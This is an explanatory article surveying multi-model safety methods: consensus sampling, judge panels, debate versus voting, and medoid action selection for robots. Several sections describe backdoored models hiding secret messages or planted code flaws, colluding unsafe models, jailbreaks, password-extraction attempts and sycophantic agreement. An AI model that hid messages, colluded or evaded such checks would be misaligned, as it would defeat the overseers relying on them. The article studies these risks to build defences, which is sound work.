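Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a method that works even when answers don't match and no agent can judge them. It targets harms that nobody can see in the output, such as a security flaw planted in a long program or a secret message hidden in an image (steganography). Cryptographers have proved that inspection cannot detect some hidden messages, so even a very capable checker would approve them.

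The method compares probabilities instead. A language model can calculate how likely it was to write any given text by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens. A model that hides a message in its output will tend to give that output a far higher probability than models with nothing to hide. The operator chooses s, the number of models out of k that are assumed to be safe, without having to know which ones they are. The operator also chooses a maximum number of attempts, R. The procedure is:

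1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives this output.
3. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all k, and accept the output with the resulting probability.
4. After a rejection, start again with a new draw. After R rejections, abstain.

The table works through the decision for two outputs, with three models and s = 2. Model C has a planted flaw that it often writes into its programs.

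| Output drawn | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average of two smallest | Average of all | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.025 | 0.03 | 83% |
| Program with the flaw | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.3 | 0.00015 | 0.1001 | 0.15% |

Each round draws a given output with a probability equal to the average of all its k probabilities. Multiplying this by the chance of acceptance cancels that average, so the round returns the output with a probability equal to the average of its s smallest probabilities. For the flawed program this is 0.015%, and it would be the same if model C wrote that program 90% of the time.

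The risk bound follows directly. For any output, the average of the s smallest probabilities is no larger than the average over any particular s models, including the s safest. Adding this up over all catastrophic outputs and over R rounds gives

risk ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models)

If two of three models each produce a catastrophic output once in a million draws, the risk with R = 10 is at most ten in a million, whatever the third model does. The bound holds for any set of outputs, so nobody has to define in advance which ones are catastrophic.

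How often the system abstains depends on the overlap between the safe models. To calculate the overlap, take the lowest probability that any safe model assigns to each possible output, then add these up. The overlap ranges from 0, when the models have no outputs in common, to 1, when they are identical. With three models, two of them safe, each round returns an output with probability at least half the overlap. If the overlap is 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is therefore at most 0.9ᴿ.

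| Maximum rounds R | Chance of abstention, at most | Risk, as a multiple of the safe models' average | The same multiple if the overlap is known to be 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 59% | 5 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 35% | 10 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 12% | 20 | 8.8 |
| 44 | 1% | 44 | 9.9 |

The last column follows from the same formulas. When each round succeeds at least 10% of the time, the system rarely reaches the later rounds, so the multiple never exceeds ten. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other rule can have a lower worst-case risk without abstaining more often.

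### Bad models and bad draws

Consensus sampling protects against a minority of bad models, but its bound on risk is never lower than the risk of the safe models. If the safe models each fail once in a thousand draws, the bound for R = 10 is one in a hundred. Three copies of a single model all assign the same probability to any given output, so the system always accepts the first draw, and the tail risk is the same as for one sample. Where the answers allow a majority vote, voting would at least remove occasional bad draws.

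The method can do much better than its bound when models fail in different ways. Suppose each of three models has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a particular catastrophic output, one that the other two would almost never produce. The two smallest probabilities for each output are then close to zero, so the system rejects these outputs nearly every time. But if all three models are equally likely to issue the same deletion command, the system accepts it as easily as a good answer.

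This is why Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that someone has trained into a model, and an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s of the models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safety training, and some jailbreaks work on many models.

The idea of keeping only outputs to which several models all give high probability comes from research on copyright. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) split the training data so that each protected work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. The combined model gives each output a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities. In their simplest example, each model reproduces a different memorized work half the time, and both write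 the same ordinary text the rest of the time. The combined model never reproduces either work.

They also trained an image generator on about 50,000 small pictures, including many extra copies of two of them. A related rule rejected any image to which the full model assigned a far higher probability than a model trained on half the data did. The rule discarded 3.5% of the outputs, and none of the 2,000 images it let through was a copy.

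Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a model can satisfy the guarantee and still enable a user to extract protected works word for word. The guarantee covers a single prompt written without knowledge of the training data, but not a long series of prompts or a prompt based on a work's ideas. This gap matters for safety too, because the bounds for consensus sampling also apply to one prompt at a time, so the risk accumulates for an agent that makes thousands of calls.

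### Hidden messages in images

To test consensus sampling, Kalai and colleagues used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images token by token. They wrote 30 short prompts, such as "a lighthouse during a storm", and set up three sources of images for each. Two were ordinary copies of the model. The third hid a made-up credit card number in its images, and a decoder recovered the number from all 150 of them. Choosing a source at random would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time.

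| Maximum rounds R | Abstained (95% interval) | Returned a hidden number (95% interval) | Abstention expected from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% (20–56%) | 0% (0–12%) | 50% |
| 2 | 23% (10–42%) | 0% (0–12%) | 25% |
| 3 | 10% (2–27%) | 0% (0–12%) | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0% (0–12%) | 0% (0–12%) | 6% |

The last column assumes that the two ordinary sources are identical and that the third, as the researchers built it, gives their images no probability. The two smallest probabilities for an ordinary image are then 0 and p, so each round succeeds half the time. The measured rates fit this, and the zero at R = 4 is probably luck.

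The experiment used only 30 prompts, so its results are consistent with a hidden number appearing in up to 12% of returned images. The theory is better evidence, since an ordinary model would almost never produce exactly the doctored image. Kalai and colleagues call the test a sanity check and say its adversary was deliberately simple. The test also avoided the method's main difficulty because it used two copies of one model, which overlap completely.

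The theory also limits how much information a bad model can leak. The model can effectively only choose which of R samples from the safe models to return, or to return none of them. A choice among these R + 1 options carries at most log₂(R + 1) bits. With R = 3 this is two bits per response, so leaking the 67-bit card number would take at least 34 responses.

### Why long texts almost never overlap

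Two safe models may word the same answer differently, and small differences in each token's probability multiply over a long text. Vyas and colleagues measured the overlap between two small language models trained in the same way on different data. They expressed the loss of overlap in bits, where each bit halves the overlap. The average loss was 0.228 bits per token for models with 350 million parameters and 0.508 bits for models with 125 million.

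If such losses add up, the loss over 100 tokens is about 23 bits, which means an overlap of one in seven million. Three models with this overlap might need around ten million rounds to return an answer even half the time. The risk bound that holds without knowing the overlap would then be ten million times the safe models' risk. The real overlap may be larger, because a model that reads the beginning of a text tends to continue in the same style, even if it would not have chosen that style itself.

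Low overlap weakens copyright protection less than it weakens protection against catastrophic outputs. The probability that a model reproduces a particular 100-token passage it has never seen is very roughly 2⁻³²⁰, which is still negligible when multiplied by 2²³. But a catastrophic command can be a few words long, and a safe model might well issue it once in a million draws. Multiplying that probability by 2²³, or about 8 million, would give a bound above 1, which is worthless.

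Models that reason before they answer also present a practical problem. The probability of the answer alone is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it, and there are far too many to add up. Vyas and colleagues had the same problem with image generators that refine noise in many steps. They applied their rule to the whole sequence of steps instead, which makes the overlap smaller.

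Kalai and colleagues suggest ways to increase overlap, most of which they have not tested. Short, tightly specified outputs, such as a chemical formula or a yes-or-no decision, overlap much more than free text. For longer outputs, several large models could write short hints that a small, trusted model uses to write the answer. Large models could also act as gatekeepers that check the small model's work. Multiplying every acceptance probability by a constant, with the result capped at 1, would make abstention much rarer but raise the risk bound by the same factor.

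*Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) introduces CP-Fuse, a more practical successor to the copyright method. At each token, CP-Fuse adjusts how much weight each of two models gets so that the text so far stays about equally likely under both. In the published examples, it reproduced much less memorized text than the original method.

### Abstention as a safety device

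When models do not overlap, consensus sampling is safe only because it returns nothing. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives the minimum price of this kind of safety. Let μ be the error rate without abstention and α the highest acceptable error rate among the answers returned. If the system withholds a share a of its answers, at most a of the errors disappear with them, and the remaining answers may contain errors at a rate of no more than α. So μ ≤ a + α(1 − a), which gives

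a ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

Lowering an error rate from 10% to 1% therefore means withholding at least 9.1% of answers. Lowering a catastrophe rate from one in a thousand to one in a million requires withholding only about 0.1% of answers if every withheld answer is a catastrophe, but about 10% if only one in a hundred is.

Systems often use agreement among samples to decide which answers to withhold. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) sets the agreement threshold using questions with known answers, and guarantees that, on average, the share of questions that receive a wrong answer stays below a chosen level. The guarantee holds only if new questions resemble those used to set the threshold, and a system that always abstains would also satisfy it. Errors that the samples share still get through, as *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) notes in a study of medical questions.

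An agent could also decide when not to act, but current agents are not reliable at this. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested agents on pairs of tasks, one they should carry out and one they should decline. On average, they correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out and 59.1% of those they should decline. Gemini 3 Flash completed 91.7% of the former but declined only 43.6% of the latter. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at abstaining (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%).

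Explicit permission to stop helps agents act more safely. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) told agents when to quit a task, which raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Because helpfulness drops so little, it makes sense to combine this instruction with any aggregation rule.

### A version that never abstains

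*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticizes consensus sampling for abstaining too often and for being vulnerable to collusion. Bad models can give good outputs almost no probability. If model C in the earlier example gave the ordinary program a probability of 0 instead of 0.04, the average of the two smallest would fall from 0.025 to 0.01, and each round would return that program less than half as often. The risk bound still holds, but the system abstains more, and a larger share of the answers it does return are bad. (Forcing a system to abstain can also be an attack in itself.)

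The proposed repair, Reliable Consensus Sampling, keeps the rejected outputs. If all R rounds fail, it takes up to s of them, starting with those with the highest chance of acceptance. For each one, it adds up the n − s largest probabilities, where n is the number of models, and returns the output with the largest sum.

This last step looks like a mistake, because bad models can inflate the largest probabilities. Suppose R = 2 and the system has drawn and rejected both programs in the earlier table. With s = 2, both remain candidates. The largest probability is 0.04 for the ordinary program and 0.3 for the flawed one, so the system returns the flawed one. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* adds a term to its risk bound for such cases, equal to the chance that all R rounds fail multiplied by the chance that the final choice is unsafe. It argues that this term becomes negligible as R grows.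 But in the simulations, the original method abstained in at least 72% of cases, and the new version would have had to make a final choice in about as many.

The simulations used probabilities derived from three Qwen models for the safe models, and altered versions of them for the unsafe ones. The "safe rate" is the share of all runs that ended with an output from a safe model, so abstentions count against it. The share that ended with an output from an unsafe model is 100% minus the safe rate and the abstention rate.

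| Setting | Method | From a safe model | Abstained | From an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | Original | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
| Unsafe minority | Reliable | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Half unsafe | Original | 15.8% | 72.5% | 11.7% |
| Half unsafe | Reliable | 81.5% | 0% | 18.5% |
| Colluding unsafe models | Original | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
| Colluding unsafe models | Reliable | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

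*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* presents the higher safe rate as a large gain in security. A smaller share of the answers returned by the new version comes from unsafe models, at 17% compared with 28% when those models are in the minority, and 32% compared with 91% when they collude. But the new version returns an answer every time, so the number of unsafe outputs per request roughly doubles in both settings. It may be the better choice for a chatbot that has to answer, but an agent that can safely stop and ask a human should use the original.

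## Do panels of judges and debates between models catch more than a simple vote?

Voting depends on how often models produce an output. Panels and debates also use models to judge the outputs. Judging works for free text and commands, where two good outputs rarely match, and it is often easier than producing an output. In a panel, several models assess an output separately, while in a debate they read each other's answers and may change their own.

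### One model proposes and several check

In the simplest arrangement, one model proposes an output and at least k of n checkers must vote to approve it. If fewer than k approve, the proposer draws a new output and the checkers vote again, so a rejection delays the answer instead of leaving the user without one.

Let b be the share of proposals that are bad. Let m be the miss rate, the chance that a checker approves a bad proposal, and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that it rejects a good one. If the checkers err independently, a bad proposal passes with probability

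P_bad = Σ C(n, j) mʲ (1 − m)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n

The same sum with 1 − f in place of m gives P_good, the chance that a good proposal passes. The chance that a released output is bad is the share of bad proposals among all those that pass:

b P_bad / (b P_bad + (1 − b) P_good)

Suppose 1% of proposals are bad, and three checkers must all approve a proposal before it is released. Each checker independently misses 10% of bad proposals and rejects 5% of good ones. Out of a million proposals, 10,000 are bad, and 10 of those pass. Of the 990,000 good ones, about 849,000 pass. About one released output in 85,000 is therefore bad, compared with one in 100 without checkers. If each proposal and each check takes one model call, the system makes about 4.7 calls per released output.

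Now suppose that 5% of the bad proposals contain a flaw that every checker misses. All 500 pass, and about one released output in 1,700 is bad, which is fifty times the earlier rate. If every checker must approve, adding checkers eventually raises the rate further, because they reject more good proposals while these 500 still pass. With twenty checkers, about one released output in 700 is bad. Requiring only two thirds of a large panel to approve avoids this increase, but the rate still can't fall below about one in 2,000.

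Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, prove that there is no such floor if the output with the highest approval rate is a good one. With suitable choices of n and k, the failure rate then falls exponentially as compute increases. Good outputs don't have to match each other or be common. The example above violates the condition, since checkers always approve the flawed proposals and approve good ones only 95% of the time.

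To choose n and k, Watts and Sokol first estimate b and the two approval rates from a sample of checked responses. If one check costs c times as much as one proposal, the average cost of a released output, measured in proposals, is

(1 + nc) / (b P_bad + (1 − b) P_good)

One way to choose n and k is to calculate the cost and failure rate for many pairs, discard any pair if another has both a lower cost and a lower failure rate, and use the cheapest remaining pair that meets the target failure rate. Running the checkers one at a time saves money because the system can stop once the remaining checks can't change the result.

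They tested the method on two tasks with six checkers. In one, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a maths problem, and GPT-4o-mini often accepted it. In the other, a customer tried to trick GPT-3.5 Turbo into revealing a password.

| | Maths problem | Password |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals in the initial sample | 62% | 22% |
| Checker approves a bad proposal | 20.6% | 18.4% |
| Checker approves a good proposal | 72.9% | 95.3% |
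| Predicted failure rate, all bad proposals alike | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Predicted failure rate, each response with its own approval rate | 17.2% | 4.2% |
| Measured failure rate in 1,000 released outputs | 15.6% | 3.2% |

Watts and Sokol say the threshold is four approvals, but their formula gives the first row of predictions only if the threshold is three. With four, it would predict 3.7% and 0.4%. The measured rates also suggest that three approvals were enough.

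The predictions are good at these high failure rates, but Watts and Sokol extrapolate to one failure in a trillion, at 109 to 160 times the cost of an unchecked output. That estimate rests on 100 responses for one task and 50 for the other. A flaw that every checker misses and that occurs in one proposal in a thousand would have only a 5% chance of appearing among 50 responses, yet it would keep the failure rate far above one in a trillion. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee their condition when the number of possible outputs is so large.

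*Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) tested unanimous approval, without redrawing, on database queries. Six open models each wrote queries for 82 requests, and every committee of one to six of these models judged all 492 queries. A query counted as correct only if it returned the same results as a human-written one on ten test databases. Small committees of strong models approved fewer wrong queries than single judges did and still passed many correct ones, but the results depended heavily on which models were on the committee.

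### Nine judges with two effective votes

The floor depends on how often every judge makes the same mistake. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and their most common label counted as correct.

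The nine judges carried as much information as 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The average judge was wrong on 32% of items, so when one judge was wrong, the other eight were also wrong about one time in six. The panel was unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of them, whereas independent judges would have been right on more than 99.9%.

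Some of these errors are debatable. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on average about 35% of people chose the panel's answer. But ambiguity can't be the main explanation, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Kohli also tried three more sophisticated ways of combining the votes on this test (MNLI), two similar ones (SNLI and AlphaNLI), and RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's reliability from the votes alone. The other two use an answer key, one to give more weight to accurate judges and the other to give less weight to judges that share errors.

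| Accuracy | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weighted by shared errors | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

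No weighting method came close to the accuracy predicted for independent judges, and the method that helped most on RewardBench made results worse on AlphaNLI. The best single judge beat every method on three of the four tests. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone made the majority vote on MNLI more accurate.

Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the temperature hardly affected the number of effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and made the panel less accurate. The three pairs of judges with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most similar pair. Kohli estimated that ten human labels per item were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, although this estimate treats all the human labelers as interchangeable.

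### Why a panel can still beat a single large judge

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) found in *Replacing Judges with Juries* that a panel of three small models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) agreed with human judgments of answers more closely than GPT-4 did, at less than a seventh of the cost. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

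| Question set | GPT-4 | Best panel member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.873 | 0.867 |

The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Verga and colleagues compared the panel with GPT-4, which was a weak judge here: each of the small models alone beat it on the first two question sets. GPT-4 seemed to use outside knowledge when it only had to compare an answer with a reference, and telling it not to "overthink" raised its score on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel was slightly better than its own best member twice and slightly worse once, which is similar to Kohli's result.

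As on the Colombian law test, combining votes still helps someone who doesn't know which model is best. A panel can also dilute a judge's bias toward its own outputs. When Verga and colleagues used models to rank chatbots, GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, although human users had ranked it fourth. The panel's ranking was closer to the human ranking than any single judge's was.

### Larger panels and stronger judges

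Adding judges to a panel helps little. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran 32 models on the same three language tests and found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. They also started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two redundant ones with weaker models that made different errors. This raised the majority's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

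Newer models make fewer errors but share more of them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 against three Gemini models and five small open models. They used 400 answer pairs from RewardBench and 300 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety-training dataset.

| Panel | Effective votes, RewardBench | Majority accuracy | Effective votes, PKU-SafeRLHF | Majority accuracy |
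|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | 2.77 | 70.5% | 2.32 | 69.0% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 1.41 | 93.3% | 1.37 | 68.0% |
| These three and three Gemini models | 1.88 | 90.0% | 1.96 | 67.3% |
| All eleven models | 3.83 | 91.5% | 3.11 | 71.3% |

On RewardBench, the panel with the fewest effective votes was the most accurate. Effective votes alone are therefore not enough to choose a panel, because weak judges can add independent information and still outvote better ones. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the mixed panel did best, but with only 300 pairs, the differences could be due to chance. The strong models lost their advantage on this dataset, so a model that judges answers well in general may not judge safety well.

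Hossain and colleagues also trained a program to choose between majority voting and more specialised rules, using 100 human-labelled examples from each new dataset. On eight fact-checking datasets, it chose plain majority voting every time.

### How debate works

In the usual form of multi-agent debate, several models first answer a question separately. In each later round, every model reads the others' latest answers and reasoning and keeps or revises its own. After the last round, the system takes a majority vote. Any gain over a single answer could therefore come from the discussion or from the vote.

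Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue that the vote does nearly all the work. In their mathematical model, each agent's belief resembles an urn of A balls, of which a share p stand for the correct answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random. It then reads N answers and adds one ball for each. If its peers are also right with probability p, about pN of the new balls stand for the correct answer, so the expected share becomes

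(pA + pN) / (A + N) = p

A debate may move one group of models towards the truth and another away from it, but the average chance of a correct answer stays the same. Mathematicians call this a martingale.

This would be a problem for suppressing rare catastrophic outputs. Suppose each of five agents independently proposes a disastrous action 1% of the time. A majority vote on their first proposals selects it about once in 100,000 times. If a debate left the average rate of proposing it unchanged but always ended in full agreement, the group would agree on the disaster 1% of the time, and a final vote would not reduce that risk.

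Real debates don't have to follow this model, because an agent can judge an argument on its merits instead of just counting answers. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this model with a theory in which agents infer a hidden concept from one another's responses. In that theory, debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions.

### Debate against voting

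Choi and colleagues ran debates among five copies of a small model on seven tests. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average accuracy was 72.1% for a single answer, 76.9% for a vote on the first answers, 73.8% after two rounds of debate and 70.5% after five. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Voting was more accurate even though the debates used several times as many model calls. On arithmetic, Qwen's vote was right 99% of the time, but after two rounds of debate the group was right only 76%.

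*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 open models. For each model, it compared a three-round debate among three copies with a vote among nine separate answers, so both methods used nine answers.

| Test | One answer | Debate | Vote among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic knowledge | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
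| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Only the difference on common sense was statistically significant. The debates processed 3.4 times as many tokens because each model had to reread the others' answers. Nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange. Teams of three different models scored about one point lower when they debated than when they voted.

Some earlier results may have understated how well debate performs. In Ferreira and colleagues' first runs, some transcripts grew too long for the models' input limit, so the models returned nothing and the grader marked the empty answers wrong. Debate scored 1.8 points below voting in those runs. After the researchers raised the limit and reran the affected debates, the gap almost disappeared.

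Debate is sometimes more accurate than majority voting. *MADIAVE* (2025) used GPT-4o to infer product attributes that listings do not state. With ten calls each, debate was right 87.9% of the time and majority voting 86.7%. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also found debate slightly more accurate on average with equal compute, although many gains in some cases were offset by losses in others. None of these studies measured catastrophic outputs.

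### Agreement without persuasion

Debate can go wrong when models adopt the majority's answer because it is the majority's. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) studied this with logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie, and a spy may do either. It found that majority pressure discouraged models from correcting errors, and that a team's success depended mainly on how well its members reasoned and how much they differed. Letting models see each other's confidence made little difference. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites experiments in which weak models corrected only 3.6% of their biased positions during debates.

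A model that switches to the majority's answer may still internally favor its original one. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined models' internal activity on questions that need an intermediate fact. To name the capital of the country where someone was born, for example, a model must first identify the country. In all four models tested, agents that had abandoned their answer to join a unanimous majority still represented the intermediate fact behind it. This held even when the researchers hid the agent's earlier answer, so the agent wasn't just rereading it.

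A unanimous result after a debate is therefore weaker evidence than the same result before it. An operator who uses debate should at least record the models' first answers, and could treat early disagreement about a dangerous action as a reason to stop, even if the models later agree.

### When a minority can win

Debate has the best chance of improving on a vote when most models are wrong but one can prove the right answer. In one of Wu and colleagues' puzzles, Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth, and Olivia says that exactly one of Violet and Rachel is. Suppose two models decide that Olivia always tells the truth. A third can point out that if Rachel is telling the truth, so is Violet, and if Rachel is lying, so is Violet. Olivia's statement must therefore be false, and the other models can check this argument without solving the rest of the puzzle.

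In Ferreira and colleagues' debates, agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right one to a wrong one in 4.0%. Teams of different models overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43% for teams of identical models. But voting on more samples improved accuracy as much for less money.

Ferreira and colleagues also note that earlier research found the clearest benefits from debate when some participants had information that others lacked. This could matter a lot for agents. If one agent has read the file showing that a storage volume holds the live database, it can show that file to the others in a debate, whereas in a vote its objection would be just one against several approvals.

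### Auditing where the reasoning divides

Another model can examine the point where agents disagree, instead of leaving the agents to persuade each other. AgentAuditor, a system built by Yang and colleagues, splits each agent's solution into steps and merges steps with similar meanings, so that the solutions form a tree. Wherever the tree branches, an auditor model is given the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, and picks the branch with the better evidence. In one example, it rejected a branch whose headcount included Kate, a person who was not in the problem.

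Auditors can also defer to the majority. Yang and colleagues therefore trained theirs on pairs of right and wrong branches with varying levels of support, so that a branch's popularity was a poor guide to whether it was right. With small models, AgentAuditor was about 3 points more accurate than majority voting on average. The gain was less than one point for the strongest model they tested.

On school mathematics, AgentAuditor found the right answer in 65% of cases where the majority was wrong but a minority was right. A judge that read the full solutions did so in only 7%. AgentAuditor also got the answer wrong in 2.7% of cases where the majority was right. It therefore improves overall accuracy if the first kind of case is more than about 4% as common as the second. If every agent makes the same mistake, AgentAuditor has no correct answer to choose.

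Letting a correct minority overrule the majority is riskier when actions can be catastrophic, because the same rule can let a single bad sample through. Suppose each of five agents independently proposes a disastrous action once in a thousand tasks. A majority vote would select it about once in a hundred million tasks. At least one agent would propose it in about 0.5% of tasks, and if an auditor wrongly sided with that agent 2.7% of the time, the action would go ahead about once in 7,000 tasks. This is better than using one agent but more than ten thousand times worse than voting. An operator can avoid most of this added risk by letting a minority's argument block an action but never approve one that the majority rejected.

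## When does a median or consensus action make a robot safer?

A robot's movement is a list of numbers, so a program can compare two proposed movements by measuring the distance between them. This is much harder with essays or commands. Acting on the median or medoid of several proposed movements protects a robot from an occasional bad one, but not from an error that most of them share.

The evidence comes from studies, mostly in simulation, of how often robots complete tasks such as putting a can in a bin. None of these studies counts injuries or damage. A robot can fail the task by harmlessly dropping the can, or complete it after knocking over a glass. Most of the failure rates are also far higher than anyone would accept for a catastrophe.

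### From random noise to movement

A robot's controller, or policy, takes in camera images and often a written instruction. Many current policies turn random starting numbers into an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, such as the gripper's next 16 positions. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, takes new images, and generates another chunk from fresh random numbers.

A task can take dozens of these rounds, and a single bad chunk can ruin it, for example by pushing the object out of reach. If each round independently has a 2% chance of going wrong, a 30-round task has a 45% chance of failing. Halving the chance per round to 1% lowers the chance of failure to 26%.

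In *Geometry Guided Self-Consistency for Physical AI*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026) drew many chunks from NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 policy at each round of a simulated task and followed each one to the end of the task. The chunks that led to success were close together, while those that led to failure were scattered. Where this pattern holds, a chunk with many near neighbours is probably good.

### Why an average can hit the obstacle

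An average of paths to the left and right of an obstacle can run straight into it, and so can a median. With an even number of samples, the median is the average of the two middle values. If two samples pass 20 cm to the left of a post and two pass 20 cm to the right, the middle values are −20 and +20, so the median is 0 and the robot hits the post.

An odd number of samples does not solve the problem, because programs usually take the median of each coordinate separately. In this example, the post is at sideways position 0 and is less than 20 cm tall:

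| Sample | Sideways position | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on the left | −20 cm | 0 cm |
| Pass on the right | +20 cm | 0 cm |
| Pass over the top | 0 cm | 20 cm |
| Median of each coordinate | 0 cm | 0 cm |

All three samples are safe, but the median combines the sideways position of one with the height of the other two and hits the post. The medoid is the path over the top, whose distances to the other two total 57 cm, compared with 68 cm for each of the others. Since the medoid is always one of the samples, it is safe whenever all the samples are.

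The medoid can still be a bad sample, however. Suppose two samples pass on the left, two pass on the right, and one heads straight for the post. The straight path is 20 cm from each of the others, for a total of 80 cm, while each safe path has a total of 100 cm, so the medoid is the path that hits the post. To avoid this, a program can choose the sample in the most crowded region, or group the samples and take the medoid of the largest group.

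### Choosing the most crowded region

Rosasco, Ceola and colleagues (2025), in *KDPE*, drew 100 chunks at every round and executed the one in the most crowded region. Leaving out a constant factor, their method gives chunk i the density

ρᵢ = (1/100) × Σⱼ exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2)

Here dᵢⱼ² adds up the squared differences between chunks i and j in the gripper's position, rotation and opening, each scaled to set how small a difference counts as close. The sum runs over all 100 chunks, and nearby chunks contribute the most. To save time, KDPE compares only the eighth action of each chunk, the last one the robot carries out before planning again.

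Rosasco and colleagues tested two versions of a policy on seven simulated tasks. As a control, they had the robot execute the least crowded chunk at every round.

| Chunk executed | Success, convolutional version | Success, transformer version |
|---|---|---|
| Most crowded of 100 | 88.2% | 81.2% |
| Random | 84.9% | 79.3% |
| Least crowded of 100 | 71.6% | 71.3% |

For the convolutional version, choosing the most isolated chunk nearly doubled the failure rate, so isolated chunks are worse on average. But a robot that always took the most isolated of 100 chunks still succeeded more than 70% of the time, so an unusual movement is often harmless. Rosasco and colleagues point out that a less likely movement may even get a robot out of an unfamiliar situation.

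Estimating the density of whole chunks instead of single actions did no better than choosing a chunk at random, probably because 100 samples are too few to estimate density in so many dimensions. A single chunk took 77 milliseconds, and KDPE added 16. With KDPE, a real robot arm lifted a plush toy in 48 of 50 attempts (45 with a single random chunk), sorted cubes in 44 of 100 (41 with a random chunk), and made coffee in 7 of 10 (6 with a random chunk). Each of these differences could be due to chance.

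### The medoid of the largest group

Dai and colleagues' method, KeyStone, is like self-consistency in language models, but for movements. In each round, it draws 4 or 16 chunks, measures the distances between them, and sorts them into two groups. It then executes the medoid of the larger group. The table shows its results on simulated tasks.

| Policy and benchmark | Chunks | One chunk | KeyStone | Share of failures removed |
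|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6, WidowX arm | 4 | 50.0% | 63.3% | 27% |
| GR00T N1.6, Google robot | 4 | 79.4% | 86.7% | 35% |
| StarVLA, WidowX arm | 16 | 52.8% | 59.7% | 15% |
| SmolVLA, LIBERO | 16 | 50.4% | 57.2% | 14% |
| X-VLA, WidowX arm | 4 | 92.7% | 95.8% | 42% |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin 2.0 | 16 | 90.0% | 93.0% | 30% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 16 | 96.8% | 97.8% | 31% |

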